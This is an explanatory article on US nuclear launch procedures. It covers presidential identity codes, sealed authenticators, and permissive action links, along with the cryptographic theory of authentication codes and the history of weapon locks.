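# Nuclear Codes That Authenticate Orders and Codes That Unlock Weapons

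## How a nuclear launch order travels and which codes it meets

"The nuclear codes" is a popular name for whatever a leader needs to start a nuclear attack. In the United States, whose arrangements former officers have described in some detail, the phrase covers at least three kinds of code. Two of them, identity codes and sealed authenticators, are used to show that an order is genuine. The president carries an identity code on a card so that a military command centre can confirm who is speaking. The crews who fire the weapons keep a sealed authenticator in a safe and compare it with a code in the message they receive. A weapon or its launcher must receive the third kind, an unlock code, before it will arm or fire, and the crew does not hold this code in advance.

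A president carries the code that identifies him but never handles the codes that the crews check. Public argument tends to treat all of these as one thing that a president either has or lacks. *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists paper on launch authority, notes that people post "this is the guy with the nuclear codes" whenever a president alarms them. In April 2026 the retired CIA analyst Larry Johnson said on a podcast that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had stopped President Trump from using the codes at a White House meeting. The White House called the story totally false, according to Open's *La storia infondata del generale che ha negato a Trump l'accesso* (2026), and Johnson later admitted that he could not confirm it, as Payne (2026) reported in *Fact Check*. The story also gets the procedure wrong, because an officer could in principle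 withhold the launch order rather than the president's code, and the chairman is not the officer who writes that order.

### From the president to the weapon

Bruce Blair sat on alert in a Minuteman missile launch centre in Montana in 1973 and later studied nuclear command at Princeton. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, gives a minute-by-minute timeline for one case, in which Russia has fired land-based missiles and the president decides to fire back before they land. The timeline starts at the Russian launch.

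The first seventeen minutes of a missile attack involve no codes. Satellites detect the missiles' exhaust within a minute. By minute 4, the warning teams at North American Aerospace Defense Command and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the strategic nuclear forces, must say how confident they are that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and set up a conference call with whichever advisers they can reach. At about minute 9, a duty officer from the command centre, a one-star general or a colonel, takes roughly a minute to brief the president on the threat and the options. Radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, and the president has until about minute 17 to choose. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review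 the options and decide.

The president uses his identity code at minute 17. The command centre, normally the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, has listened to the conference from the start. When the president names an option, the centre's staff challenge him to prove who he is, and he answers from the "biscuit", the card that holds his Gold Codes. The timeline allows thirty seconds for the exchange. Blair wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article from early 2018, that the authentication itself takes a few seconds. The card is separate from the "football", the satchel of war plans that a military aide carries near the president.

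Between minutes 18 and 20, the command centre turns the decision into a launch order and transmits it. The order, called an emergency action message in the US, is about half the length of a tweet. It specifies which war plan to carry out and when to fire, and contains two codes, one that crews compare with their sealed authenticators and one that unlocks the weapons. Neither code comes from the president, and according to Blair's 2018 article, only the Pentagon centre and its alternates hold the codes that go into an order.

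The crews have the order from minute 20. In a missile launch centre, they compare the authentication codes. If the codes match, they set the missiles to the chosen plan, unlock the selected ones and send the launch signal. The whole process takes no more than about two minutes. Submarine crews also compare the codes while the boat rises to a launch depth of 150 feet and the missiles' guidance gyroscopes spin up. Silo missiles launch in a staggered salvo between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land from minute 27. Submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, each releasing a missile every 15 seconds. Bombers from US bases need eight to twelve hours to reach the point where they can attack.

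Every step that involves a code therefore happens within about five minutes, most of which is spent composing, sending and acting on the message.

A president who wanted to strike first would use the same path, without the warning and the deadline. Blair's two articles differ on how long launch would take after the president's order. In 2018 he wrote that as many as 400 silo missiles would launch in less than five minutes and that submarines would fire after roughly fifteen. His 2020 timeline implies five to ten minutes for the silos and around twenty for the submarines. He also wrote in 2018 that if an order came without an earlier rise in alert, submarines would surface to confirm that it was valid.

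| Code | Question it answers | Who presents it | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code | Is this the president speaking? | The president, from the card | The command centre |
| Sealed authenticator | Did this launch order come from a command centre entitled to send it? | The command centre, in the launch order | The launch crew, against the code in its safe |
| Unlock code | May this weapon or launcher arm or fire? | The command centre sends it in the launch order, and the launch crew enters it | The lock in the weapon or launcher |

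Only the command centre checks the president's identity. His identity code is not included in the launch order, so the crews cannot check it. When their codes match, they assume that he gave the order, but the match shows only that the sender held the right codes. Blair wrote that launch officers like him would not have known whether the president had approved an order or an unauthorised source had sent it.

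### Where the accounts differ, and how far to trust them

Published accounts agree on the president, the card and the Pentagon, but disagree about who else takes part. The Congressional Research Service, in a primer updated in 2025 or later, says the president sends the order to the Pentagon and to STRATCOM, which then prepares the weapons for launch. Blair says the command centre sends the order straight to the crews, and STRATCOM receives its copy at the same moment, almost certainly too late to stop a launch. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, supports Blair on the route. It traces communications from the president to the National Military Command Center and from there to the submarines, bombers and missiles.

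Sources disagree about the defence secretary's role. Two earlier editions of the primer, Congressional Research Service (2021) and Congressional Research Service (2024), said that the secretary would "possibly" contribute to the process through confirmation. Blair denied in 2018 that the secretary confirms anything, and the later edition omits the sentence. Accounts of the role of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs also differ. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in a September 2021 memorandum that the chairman would join a conference to authenticate the president's orders, although he was outside the chain of command. In Blair's account, the order passes through the Joint Chiefs' organisation without the chairman's personal involvement. In both accounts, the president needs nobody's agreement. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks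 that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

The public record is thin because the codes and much of the procedure are secret. Blair had handled launch keys and authenticators, but decades before he wrote, and for some later changes he relied on conversations with senior generals. He also co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and wrote both articles to argue for reform, so his verdict on the system calls for more caution than his description of its steps. The Congressional Research Service relies partly on other people's accounts and says only that the president's codes are "reportedly" on the card. The US Department of Defense asks readers to treat its *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) as "more of an unofficial reference document", and the handbook's chapter on command is most useful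 on centres, aircraft and communication links. Even the size of the network is uncertain. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, Hayes (2021) collected counts of its component systems that range from 107 to as many as 160. The account of the order's route is fairly reliable, because a former launch officer and the Pentagon agree on it. The timings in minutes are one expert's estimate for one scenario, as things stood in 2020.

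### Positive and negative control

The codes serve two aims that pull against each other. Positive control means that the weapons fire when properly ordered. Negative control means that they never fire otherwise. Hayes applies the terms to organisational habits as well as to hardware, so a rule about who may enter a room can be a negative control just as a lock can. (The Pentagon handbook uses "positive control" more loosely, in the same breath as safety and security.)

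Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, calls this conflict the always/never dilemma, a term taken from the political scientist Peter Feaver. A government that lets lower-level commanders fire on their own authority can answer an attack faster, but it removes layers of approval that might have stopped an unwanted launch. Close supervision from the capital keeps those layers but slows the response, and an enemy who destroys the leadership first may prevent any response at all.

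The two-person rule is an important negative control that needs no code. It requires at least two authorised people to be present for any critical action, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. In a Minuteman launch centre, both officers must agree that an order is valid. The safe that holds the sealed authenticators has two locks, and neither officer can open both. The switches for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both, and a second launch centre must also verify the order and turn its keys. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree that the order is valid.

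One night in 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the Pentagon sent Blair and his crewmate a message to get ready to fire. They opened the safe, took out the launch keys and the codes for authenticating a launch order, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited, but no launch order came.

The two-person rule guards against a single rogue or mistaken officer. It does much less against two officers who agree with each other or who have both accepted a forged message. It also does not apply at the top of the chain of command, where one person decides and the identity code confirms only who that person is.

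Of the codes, the identity code comes closest to serving negative control without slowing a real order. It stops an impostor from getting the command centre to act, and the check takes very little time, though a president who had mislaid the card would presumably lose more.

Further down the chain of command, a sealed authenticator helps crews detect false orders. A mismatch gives a crew a reason not to fire but doesn't physically prevent them from firing. A match helps positive control because the crew can act at once without calling anyone for confirmation. False orders can come from a crew's own side as well as from enemies. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

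The unlock code acts on the weapon itself. A crew that has not received the code cannot fire the weapon, so negative control no longer depends on the crew's obedience. Arceneaux makes this point about permissive action links, the coded locks in or on nuclear weapons, which separate control over nuclear forces from physical possession of them. The lock also weakens positive control, because even a loyal crew cannot fire if an attack destroys every command centre before one of them can send the code. As Blair observed in discussing cyberattack, a missile responds to the correct code whoever sends it, so the protection depends on who keeps the code as well as on the lock.

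## Codes that prove an order is genuine

Two checks come between a president's decision and a crew that acts on it. The command centre first uses the identity code to check the president. The crew then uses the sealed authenticator to check the message. Both checks compare a code with a stored copy, which is fast but requires whoever does the checking to hold a copy that an impostor could use.

### The command centre checks the president

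The president's card is about the size of a credit card and carries a column of codes. An opaque plastic cover hides the codes until the president snaps it in two, so an intact cover shows that nobody has read them. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly generates new Gold Codes every day. It supplies them to the White House, the Pentagon, STRATCOM and the Navy aircraft that relay orders to submarines.

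After the president names an option, the deputy director for operations at the command centre challenges him with two letters of the phonetic alphabet, in which D, for example, is "Delta". The president reads that day's letters from the card. The officer compares them with his own copy and confirms or rejects them.

The exchange shows only that the speaker can read the card. The officer also has reason to believe he is talking to the president, because the centre has been listening to the conference from the start. That reason is weaker if an intruder controls the line. Blair warned in 2018 of a growing danger that cyber intruders could generate false presidential commands with matching authentication.

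### The crew checks the order

A launch crew can't question the president, so it checks only the message. In a Minuteman launch centre, the two officers unlock the safe together, take out the sealed authenticator, break the seal and compare the code inside with the code in the launch order. If the codes differ, the order is not valid.

The Navy handles these codes separately from its other secret keys. The Naval Communications Security Material System's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2010), amended up to 2015, contains the rules for storing, shipping and destroying cryptographic material across the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard, but it excludes the "Two-Person Controlled" material of the Sealed Authentication System. Commands that hold such material must follow a separate instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the office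 that keeps central records of ordinary keys may not tell them how to dispose of it. The manual is official confirmation that the system exists and that two people must control it, but it does not describe the codes.

At a House subcommittee hearing in March 1976, a questioner asked Admiral Gerald Miller how people down the chain of command know that an order came from the president rather than an impostor. Miller replied that they receive, along with the order, "an authentication that the order is valid". He said this applied almost all the way down to the weapon and, in some instances, at the weapon itself.

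Miller vouched for the order, but the question was about the president. Vouching for the order also vouches for the president only if the command centre has checked him properly and nobody else has used its codes. Blair wrote that the sealed authenticators have always been strictly in military hands, so a match authenticates the post that sent the order, not the president. An officer at that post could send a matching order without him.

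Such an order would sometimes have been legal. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan either gave senior commanders advance authority to fire in some emergencies or left an earlier authorization in place. An order from one of those commanders would have passed the crew's check like any other.

The 1973 alert, when Blair and his crewmate opened their safe and waited, nearly demonstrated this. President Nixon had gone to bed, "under the influence" by Blair's account, and while he slept a group led by Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ordered the worldwide alert. Nobody in the launch centre knew this, and they could not have learned it from a launch order with matching codes.

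### Why the checker's copy is dangerous

Both checks rely on a shared secret, a value that the sender and the checker hold and an opponent does not. The checker needs a copy for comparison, and anyone with that copy could use it to pass the check himself. An officer who can check the president's answer could read that answer to another command centre. A crew that has opened its authenticator knows the code that a genuine order would contain. The command centre sends one order to many crews, which suggests that many safes hold matching codes, and a thief needs to get into only one of them.

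This is why the codes are sealed and why it takes two people to reach them. A seal can't stop two people who work together to open it, but a broken seal shows that somebody has looked, so the custodian can replace the code before anyone uses it.

*Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974) introduced the mathematics of the problem with a story about a casino. The manager has been under-reporting the takings from the slot machines and keeping the difference. The owner puts a key generator in each machine and keeps a duplicate. The machine encodes the day's takings with the key and punches the result on a paper tape, which the manager mails to the owner. The manager knows the true takings and the encoding method, and he can alter the tape, but he doesn't know the key. If he sends a false tape, it may correspond to no possible takings, in which case the owner will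 catch him.

The owner could forge a perfect tape with his duplicate, but he has no reason to cheat himself. In *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, Simmons (1985) explicitly assumed that the sender and the receiver trust each other completely. Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers parts of US nuclear weapons. He thought the assumption unrealistic in commerce, where a sender may disown a message and a receiver may invent one. *Lower bounds on the probability of deception in authentication with arbitration* (1994) worked out limits for cases where either may cheat.

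Nuclear forces trust crews with the codes but do not let any officer hold them alone.

### The odds of a forgery

The simplest attack is to guess the code. If a code has n characters, each chosen at random from an alphabet of size a, there are aⁿ possible codes, so one guess succeeds with probability a⁻ⁿ. For two letters, as in the president's exchange, that is 1 in 676. The lengths of the codes in launch orders are secret, but for a hypothetical six-character code drawn from 26 letters and ten digits, the probability is about 1 in 2.2 billion.

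An opponent's chance of guessing the code rises in proportion to the number of different codes he can try. A short code is adequate only where a wrong answer ends the conversation, and a command centre would be unlikely to let a caller try all 676 replies.

Simmons distinguished impersonation, in which an opponent sends a false message when the sender has sent nothing, from substitution, in which the opponent intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with another. A code that does not depend on the content of the order does not prevent substitution, because the opponent can copy the code into an order that names a different war plan.

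Public descriptions of the sealed authenticator mention only a comparison of codes. They do not explain whether anything else in the message ties the code to the plan and the time, or how encryption protects the link. Blair wrote that the command centre sends the order over several channels, which is at least one obstacle to tampering because an opponent who altered one copy would have to deal with the others.

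An authentication code, in the mathematical sense, is designed to detect the substitution of a false message for a real one. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags don't match. An ordinary checksum catches accidental errors but not forgeries, since anyone can compute a new checksum for an altered message.

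If the two sides pick one of |K| possible keys at random and use it for a single message, the opponent's best deception against any such scheme succeeds with probability at least 1/√|K|. Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane first derived this limit, and Simmons built a general theory around it.

The argument takes three steps:

1. Suppose that a certain message, with its tag, passes the check under N of the |K| keys. An opponent who sends it unprompted succeeds with probability N/|K|.
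2. Suppose instead that he sees the sender transmit that message. He now knows that the key is one of those N. He picks one of them at random, computes the tag for a different order and succeeds with probability at least 1/N.
3. The two probabilities multiply to 1/|K|, so they can't both be smaller than 1/√|K|.

A designer who lowers one risk below that level raises the other above it. Johansson's *Lecture 15*, a set of slides from Lund University, derives the same bound from information theory and concludes that good protection against impersonation requires each genuine message to reveal a lot about the key.

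The bound halves the useful length of a key. A hypothetical 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, but the opponent always has a deception that succeeds with probability at least 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A fixed code that ignores the content of the order is an extreme case of the same trade-off, because impersonation succeeds with probability only 1/|K| but substitution always succeeds.

Johansson also gives a scheme that meets the bound exactly and is simple enough to work by hand. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so the numbers wrap round from 100 to 0. The key is a pair of secret numbers, e₁ and e₂, each from 0 to 100, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible keys. The tag for order number s is e₁ + s × e₂. If e₁ is 17 and e₂ is 5, order 12 has the tag 17 + 12 × 5 = 77.

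An opponent who sees order 12 with its tag can rule out all but 101 keys. Each remaining key gives a different tag for order 40, so he has one chance in 101, or 1/√10,201, of choosing the correct tag, 15.

The protection disappears if the sender uses the same key again. An opponent who has the tags for orders 12 and 40 has two equations in two unknowns and can solve for the key. *Artificial-Noise-Aided Message Authentication Codes with Information-Theoretic Security* (2015) proves that in every scheme of this type that meets the bound, a forgery is certain to succeed after two messages under one key.

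A nuclear force that used such a scheme would need a stock of keys. In the exercises Blair describes, the war unfolded in phases over two simulated days, and crews received and authenticated new orders as it escalated.

One-use keys are inconvenient, but research on them continues because their guarantee doesn't depend on the opponent's computing power. Liu and Mahdavifar (2026), in *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking*, build tags with the error-correction encoders that communication systems already contain. Their schemes limit the probability of successful impersonation to 2⁻ˡ, the lowest possible for a tag of l bits.

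### Signatures, and what they cost on a slow radio

Unlike these measures, a digital signature lets a crew check an order without keeping a secret in its safe that a thief could use to forge one. The signer keeps a private key and gives the checkers a matching public key. He computes the signature from the private key and the whole text of the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, but can't use that key to produce a signature for another text. If someone changes the plan or the firing time, the check fails.

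Message authentication codes fall between the one-use schemes and signatures. Like the one-use schemes, they use a shared key, but the same key can authenticate many messages. In exchange, their security depends on the opponent having limited computing power.

| Method | What the checker holds | Can the checker forge? | What else could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code compared with a copy | The code | Yes | A lucky guess, or copying the code from a genuine message |
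| One-use authentication code | The secret key | Yes | A lucky guess, or use of the key a second time |
| Message authentication code | The secret key | Yes | A lucky guess, or enough computing power |
| Digital signature | The public key | No | Theft of the private key, or enough computing power |

Signatures bring problems of their own. The private key becomes the thing to steal, and a command centre and its alternates would all need to use it, or keys of their own, within a minute or two. The crew must be sure that its public key is the right one, because anyone who swapped it could then give the crew orders. A recorded order also keeps its valid signature for ever unless the text contains a date or serial number that the crew checks. Johansson adds that signatures depend on the difficulty of problems such as factoring, and that the very large numbers involved make them slower than the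 alternatives. And two officers can compare six characters on paper, whereas they would need a computer to check a signature. (That last objection does not apply to a weapon that checks signatures itself.)

The length of a digital signature is another drawback. In the 1980s, extremely low frequency radio, which can reach deeply submerged submarines, carried about one bit a minute after error correction. At that rate, a signature of 512 bits, a common modern size, would take about eight and a half hours to send. The invented six-character code, which carries about 31 bits, would take about half an hour. In Blair's timeline, the command centre has two minutes to write and send the whole order.

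This example is extreme. The US Navy closed its extremely low frequency transmitters in 2004, and very low frequency radio, which submarines can receive nearer the surface, is much faster. At an assumed 50 bits a second, roughly the speed of an old teleprinter, the same signature takes about ten seconds to send. Signatures are therefore too long for the slowest links but add little delay on the others.

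### Lost cards and a practice order sent as real

Published accounts describe three presidents who lost track of their codes. Jimmy Carter's codes went to the dry cleaner in his clothes. Ronald Reagan's ended up with the FBI, whose agents took his clothing from the hospital after the 1981 attempt on his life. Peter Feaver's 1992 book records both cases. In October 2010, the press reported a new book's claim that Bill Clinton had lost his codes while in office.

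If the president's card is lost, somebody else may be able to answer the challenge, and the president can't. The codes are replaced daily, so an old card soon becomes useless to whoever finds it, and the finder would still have to get through to the command centre and pass for the president. But the president remains unable to authenticate an order until somebody notices that the card is missing and gives him a new one. When he has only a few minutes to decide, that is probably the more serious danger.

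The crew's check can also fail if someone entitled to send orders makes a mistake. After the command centre sends a launch order, STRATCOM's main task is to retransmit it, and Blair reports that it once passed on a practice order as real. He mentions this in a single sentence in a note to his timeline. He gives no date and does not say whether the order reached any crews, what codes it carried or how anyone discovered the error. No other public source used here confirms it.

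How alarming the incident was depends on those missing details. If exercise orders carry codes that don't match the authenticators in the crews' safes, the crews would have rejected the order when they compared the two. If the order went out with real codes, it would have passed the check, which only detects senders who lack the codes and can't catch someone who has them and uses them by mistake.

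A genuine order also doesn't guarantee that the crew will carry it out correctly. Blair pointed out that a launch crew could switch war plans by typing one wrong digit, and so hit Moscow instead of missiles in Siberia.

### Harold Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane President". The Air Force discharged him for asking. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who told the story in Slate in 2011, wrote that once a president issues an order, the procedure checks only the identity of those giving it and the authenticity of the message. It does not test whether the order, or the person behind it, is sane.

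Matching codes don't show that an order is legal. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but a launch crew has little to judge by, because the order specifies a war plan and a time without giving the reasons. Blair wrote that military lawyers had already certified the target plans as lawful in certain circumstances. A crew underground can confirm that the codes match, but not that the circumstances are the ones the lawyers had in mind.

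A president who is drunk, deluded or misled by a false warning can still read two letters from a card. The command centre would then send an order that every crew would correctly find to be genuine. Any check on the president's judgement has to come before the centre writes that order. Proposals to have other officials certify the president's order would add a check at that stage.

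## Codes that unlock a weapon

Identity codes and sealed authenticators give people a reason to act. An unlock code operates a switch.

### A switch in the arming circuit

A nuclear weapon can't detonate until electric current has passed through a series of switches and charged the equipment that fires its conventional explosives. A permissive action link (PAL) adds one more switch to the series and holds it open. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the arrangement in a memo of January 1961:

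1. The designers put a small decoder in a part of the weapon that is hard to reach, and run a cable from it to a connector near the surface.
2. The crew plugs in a controller and enters the code.
3. If the signal is correct, the decoder closes its switch and completes the arming circuit. With any other signal, or with none, the circuit stays broken.

Agnew wanted the code to be resettable. The early version of the lock that he took to a closed hearing in Washington had a four-digit code, which two custodians entered by turning knobs. Each knew only part of it, so neither could open the lock alone.

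The correct code unlocks the weapon but does not set it off. According to *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), a page on the independent website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the weapon also needs a separate arming signal. Sensors inside it must then register the acceleration, free fall and other conditions of a real delivery, in the right order.

Agnew's memo is good evidence for the principle but weak evidence of what is inside a modern weapon. Later designs are classified. Donald Cotter, who helped develop the first PALs at Sandia, wrote in 1987 that newer ones used electronics "based on cryptological techniques", and published accounts add little to that.

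### US weapons on allied airfields

The switch began as a safety device. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains that by 1960 designers were fitting weapons with sensors that blocked arming until the weapon had gone through flight conditions. These sensors did not work for demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of pulses from outside the weapon, so the pulses could take the place of flight conditions. Stevens calls the pulses a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". Agnew heard about the switch at a routine briefing.

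In December 1960 Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who were inspecting US weapons at NATO bases. By later accounts, they found American control inadequate and possibly illegal. On German and Turkish runways they saw aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, with allied pilots in the cockpits. At the German airfield, the only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. After the trip, Agnew saw Sandia's switch as a possible answer to the committee's worry about control.

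Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961 and early 1962. Some of the studies found existing security sufficient and recommended no new hardware. The armed services objected to the original name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on "permissive action link". Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades but took no part in these events, and he relied on documents and on people who did.

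President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in May 1962. His memo is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), in which Kennedy made the decision. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

- safeguarding weapons against one psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
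- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing measures already partly protected weapons against a lone psychotic. No available equipment could fully protect a seized weapon. He thought the locks on offer would probably be decisive against an individual and would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons, but he did not claim they would prevent it.

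Wiesner gave Kennedy five programmes to choose from. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost about $3 million. The largest covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands in Europe, American or allied, including those for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962.

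Some weapons received less protection. Bombs that could not quickly be fitted with the electromechanical lock got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The bomb would not work without this plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The plan included no protection for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry far forward.

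*Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), an official's report on a visit to the laboratories, says that Sandia was concentrating on a limited but simple device, mainly for the Jupiter missiles, and that the Livermore weapons laboratory was also working on the link. The locks had not reached the Jupiters in Turkey by the Cuban missile crisis that October. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Locks would have made this instruction much less necessary.

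In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top national priority. But that August the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision about the Minuteman missiles based at home until a feasibility report was ready.

Many officers disliked the locks. Stevens recalls their lasting resentment of civilians who, as they saw it, had forced on them hardware that made a retaliatory mission less likely to succeed. This was another instance of the always/never dilemma. One advantage that helped win the officers over was that commanders could scatter locked weapons in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, without giving up control over their use.

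Installation took much longer than Kennedy had planned. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. In 1981 about half the US nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, according to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's 1987 study *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*.

### From three digits to twelve

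The US government gave its PALs category letters as the designs changed. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) officially lists the types then in service and describes them as supplements to "administrative controls", meaning the existing rules and guards. The table combines this list with later unofficial accounts.

| Type | Length of code | Limit on tries | Codes that open one weapon | Other reported functions |
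|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | None reported | One | Some versions let two people each hold half the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | None reported | One | Portable controller, used on the ground |
| Category B | 4 digits | Later versions only | One | Control from the cockpit; the crew can check the code, relock the weapon or change the code |
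| Category C | 6 digits | Yes | One | None reported |
| Category D | 6 digits | Yes | Several (six in 1975) | Group unlocking, training codes, codes that disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Yes | Several | Similar to category D |

The public lists have no category E, and most of them leave out category C, which may only be a late version of category B. They also differ on what happens after too many wrong codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout, while Stein and Feaver wrote that a category D or F weapon becomes permanently inoperative and has to go back to the factory for reassembly. The difference matters to a commander, who can recover from a lockout in the field if somebody there can reset the lock.

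Category A and B locks each accept only one code. If every weapon has its own code, a commander must send fifty codes to release fifty weapons, but if they all share one, he can't release one weapon without making it possible to use the rest. Category D locks solve this problem by accepting several codes. A weapon can share one code with a large group and another with a small one, so a single short transmission unlocks whichever group the commander chooses.

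Changing a code, or rekeying, makes the old one worthless to anyone who has learned it. Custodians usually rekey on a regular schedule. A code management system that the US brought into full use between 2001 and 2004 was meant to make rekeying quicker. The locks remain in service; the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) refers to a technical manual, under joint rules with the Pentagon, for handling the codes of PAL-equipped weapons.

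### Why the lock counts wrong answers

An officer who hears a wrong answer can end the call, but no officer monitors a lock in a storage bunker, so the designers had to build a limit on wrong attempts into the device.

Someone who tries t different codes against a random n-digit code has a t/10ⁿ chance of finding it. With six digits, ten tries give a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Published accounts don't include the number of tries the locks allow. The figures in the table are based on an assumed limit of ten tries or, for a lock with no limit, an assumed rate of one try every ten seconds.

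| Digits | Possible codes | Chance of success in ten tries | Time to try every code if there is no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 28 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 116 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | About 317,000 years |

A machine that could enter a hundred codes a second would try every four-digit code in under two minutes and every six-digit code in under three hours. On average, it would find the right code in half that time. Without a limit on attempts, a code of four or six digits therefore only gives guards time to arrive. A limit keeps an intruder's chance of guessing the code the same however long they have the weapon.

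A guess is more likely to succeed if several codes open the same weapon. If any of six different codes will open a category D weapon, ten tries have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success. With twelve-digit codes, the chance would be only 1 in 100 million, even if a thousand codes opened the same weapon.

A limit on tries also threatens positive control, because a loyal crew can mistype. If a tired officer gets each digit wrong one time in a hundred, he will enter a six-digit code wrongly about 6 per cent of the time and a twelve-digit code about 11 per cent of the time. If the lock allowed only three tries, he would fail with the longer code about once in every 680 times he had to unlock the weapon. With ten tries he would almost never fail, and an intruder's chance of guessing twelve digits would still be negligible, so designers who use a long code can safely allow more tries.

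All these odds assume a random code. They would not have applied to Minuteman missiles if the unlock code was once eight zeros, as Blair claimed and the Air Force disputed.

### Locks in the warhead and locks in the launch system

A PAL is in or on the weapon, but other locks are in the aircraft, missile system or submarine that delivers it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, calls the whole subject "use control" and separates these layers:

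- **In the warhead:** PALs, devices that disable critical parts on command, and systems that may detect tampering and disable the warhead in response.
- **In the weapon system:** the Code Enable System, which needs a code before the arming circuits of bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers and submarines will work, and the Positive Enable System, which needs a code before an intercontinental missile can launch.
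- **In the way the forces operate:** crews may remove an essential component and store it elsewhere until a launch order arrives.

A permissive action link (PAL) protects a weapon that somebody might steal from a bunker or a convoy. A lock in the launch system stops a crew from firing a missile without authorization from its silo, where concrete and guards already protect the warhead.

For most of the deployed strategic force, the unlock code in a launch order seems to work on the launch system. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, write that PALs protect warheads during transport and storage, and that technicians open those for silo and submarine missiles before they mount the warheads. Such missiles carry more than 80 per cent of deployed US strategic weapons, by their count. The launch crews hold the keys, but without the unlock codes they can't arm, target or fire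 the missiles. (Some of these codes are selective and one is universal.)

The article gives no source for the point about mounting, but Philippe and Weiner were well placed to know. Philippe had worked as a safety and security engineer on strategic nuclear weapon systems, and Weiner had served on the Joint Staff. The Pentagon manual supports them on silo missiles, describing a code required before launch. Older accounts differ on submarines, saying that naval weapons at sea had no PALs in use at all. Under either account, the warhead in a submarine's missile does not need a PAL code before launch.

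Strategic bombers and land-based missiles received their coded launch-system locks by 1976 or 1977, according to Blair, after officials had begun to worry about insiders as well as allies and thieves. The B-1 bomber, when it carried nuclear weapons, used both kinds of lock. Ground personnel opened the PALs in its weapons before an alert aircraft took off, but the crew still couldn't release the weapons until they received an authorisation code for a second lock, a coded switch. In some other aircraft the crew could operate the PALs from the cockpit, but the B-1 lacked the equipment, apparently to save money.

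Orders may have carried something like an unlocking code even before PALs existed. *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, which the State Department later published in censored form, records a 1961 conversation in which an official described a measure already in use in the United States. The "Go" signal to airborne bombers included an item that the crew could apply to the weapon. The censors removed the item's name, so it is unclear whether it was a code.

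The Navy was the last to accept such controls, in about 1997. Its weapons faced little risk of capture, and no foreign unit held them. Submarines are also hard to reach by radio, so a code might not get through. Before then, the Navy relied on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. Blair and colleagues write that two senior officers must now take the firing key from a safe. By other accounts, nobody on board knows the combination until it arrives with the launch order. In that arrangement, the code opens the safe and is not entered into the electrical system.

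### Signals that guard against accidents

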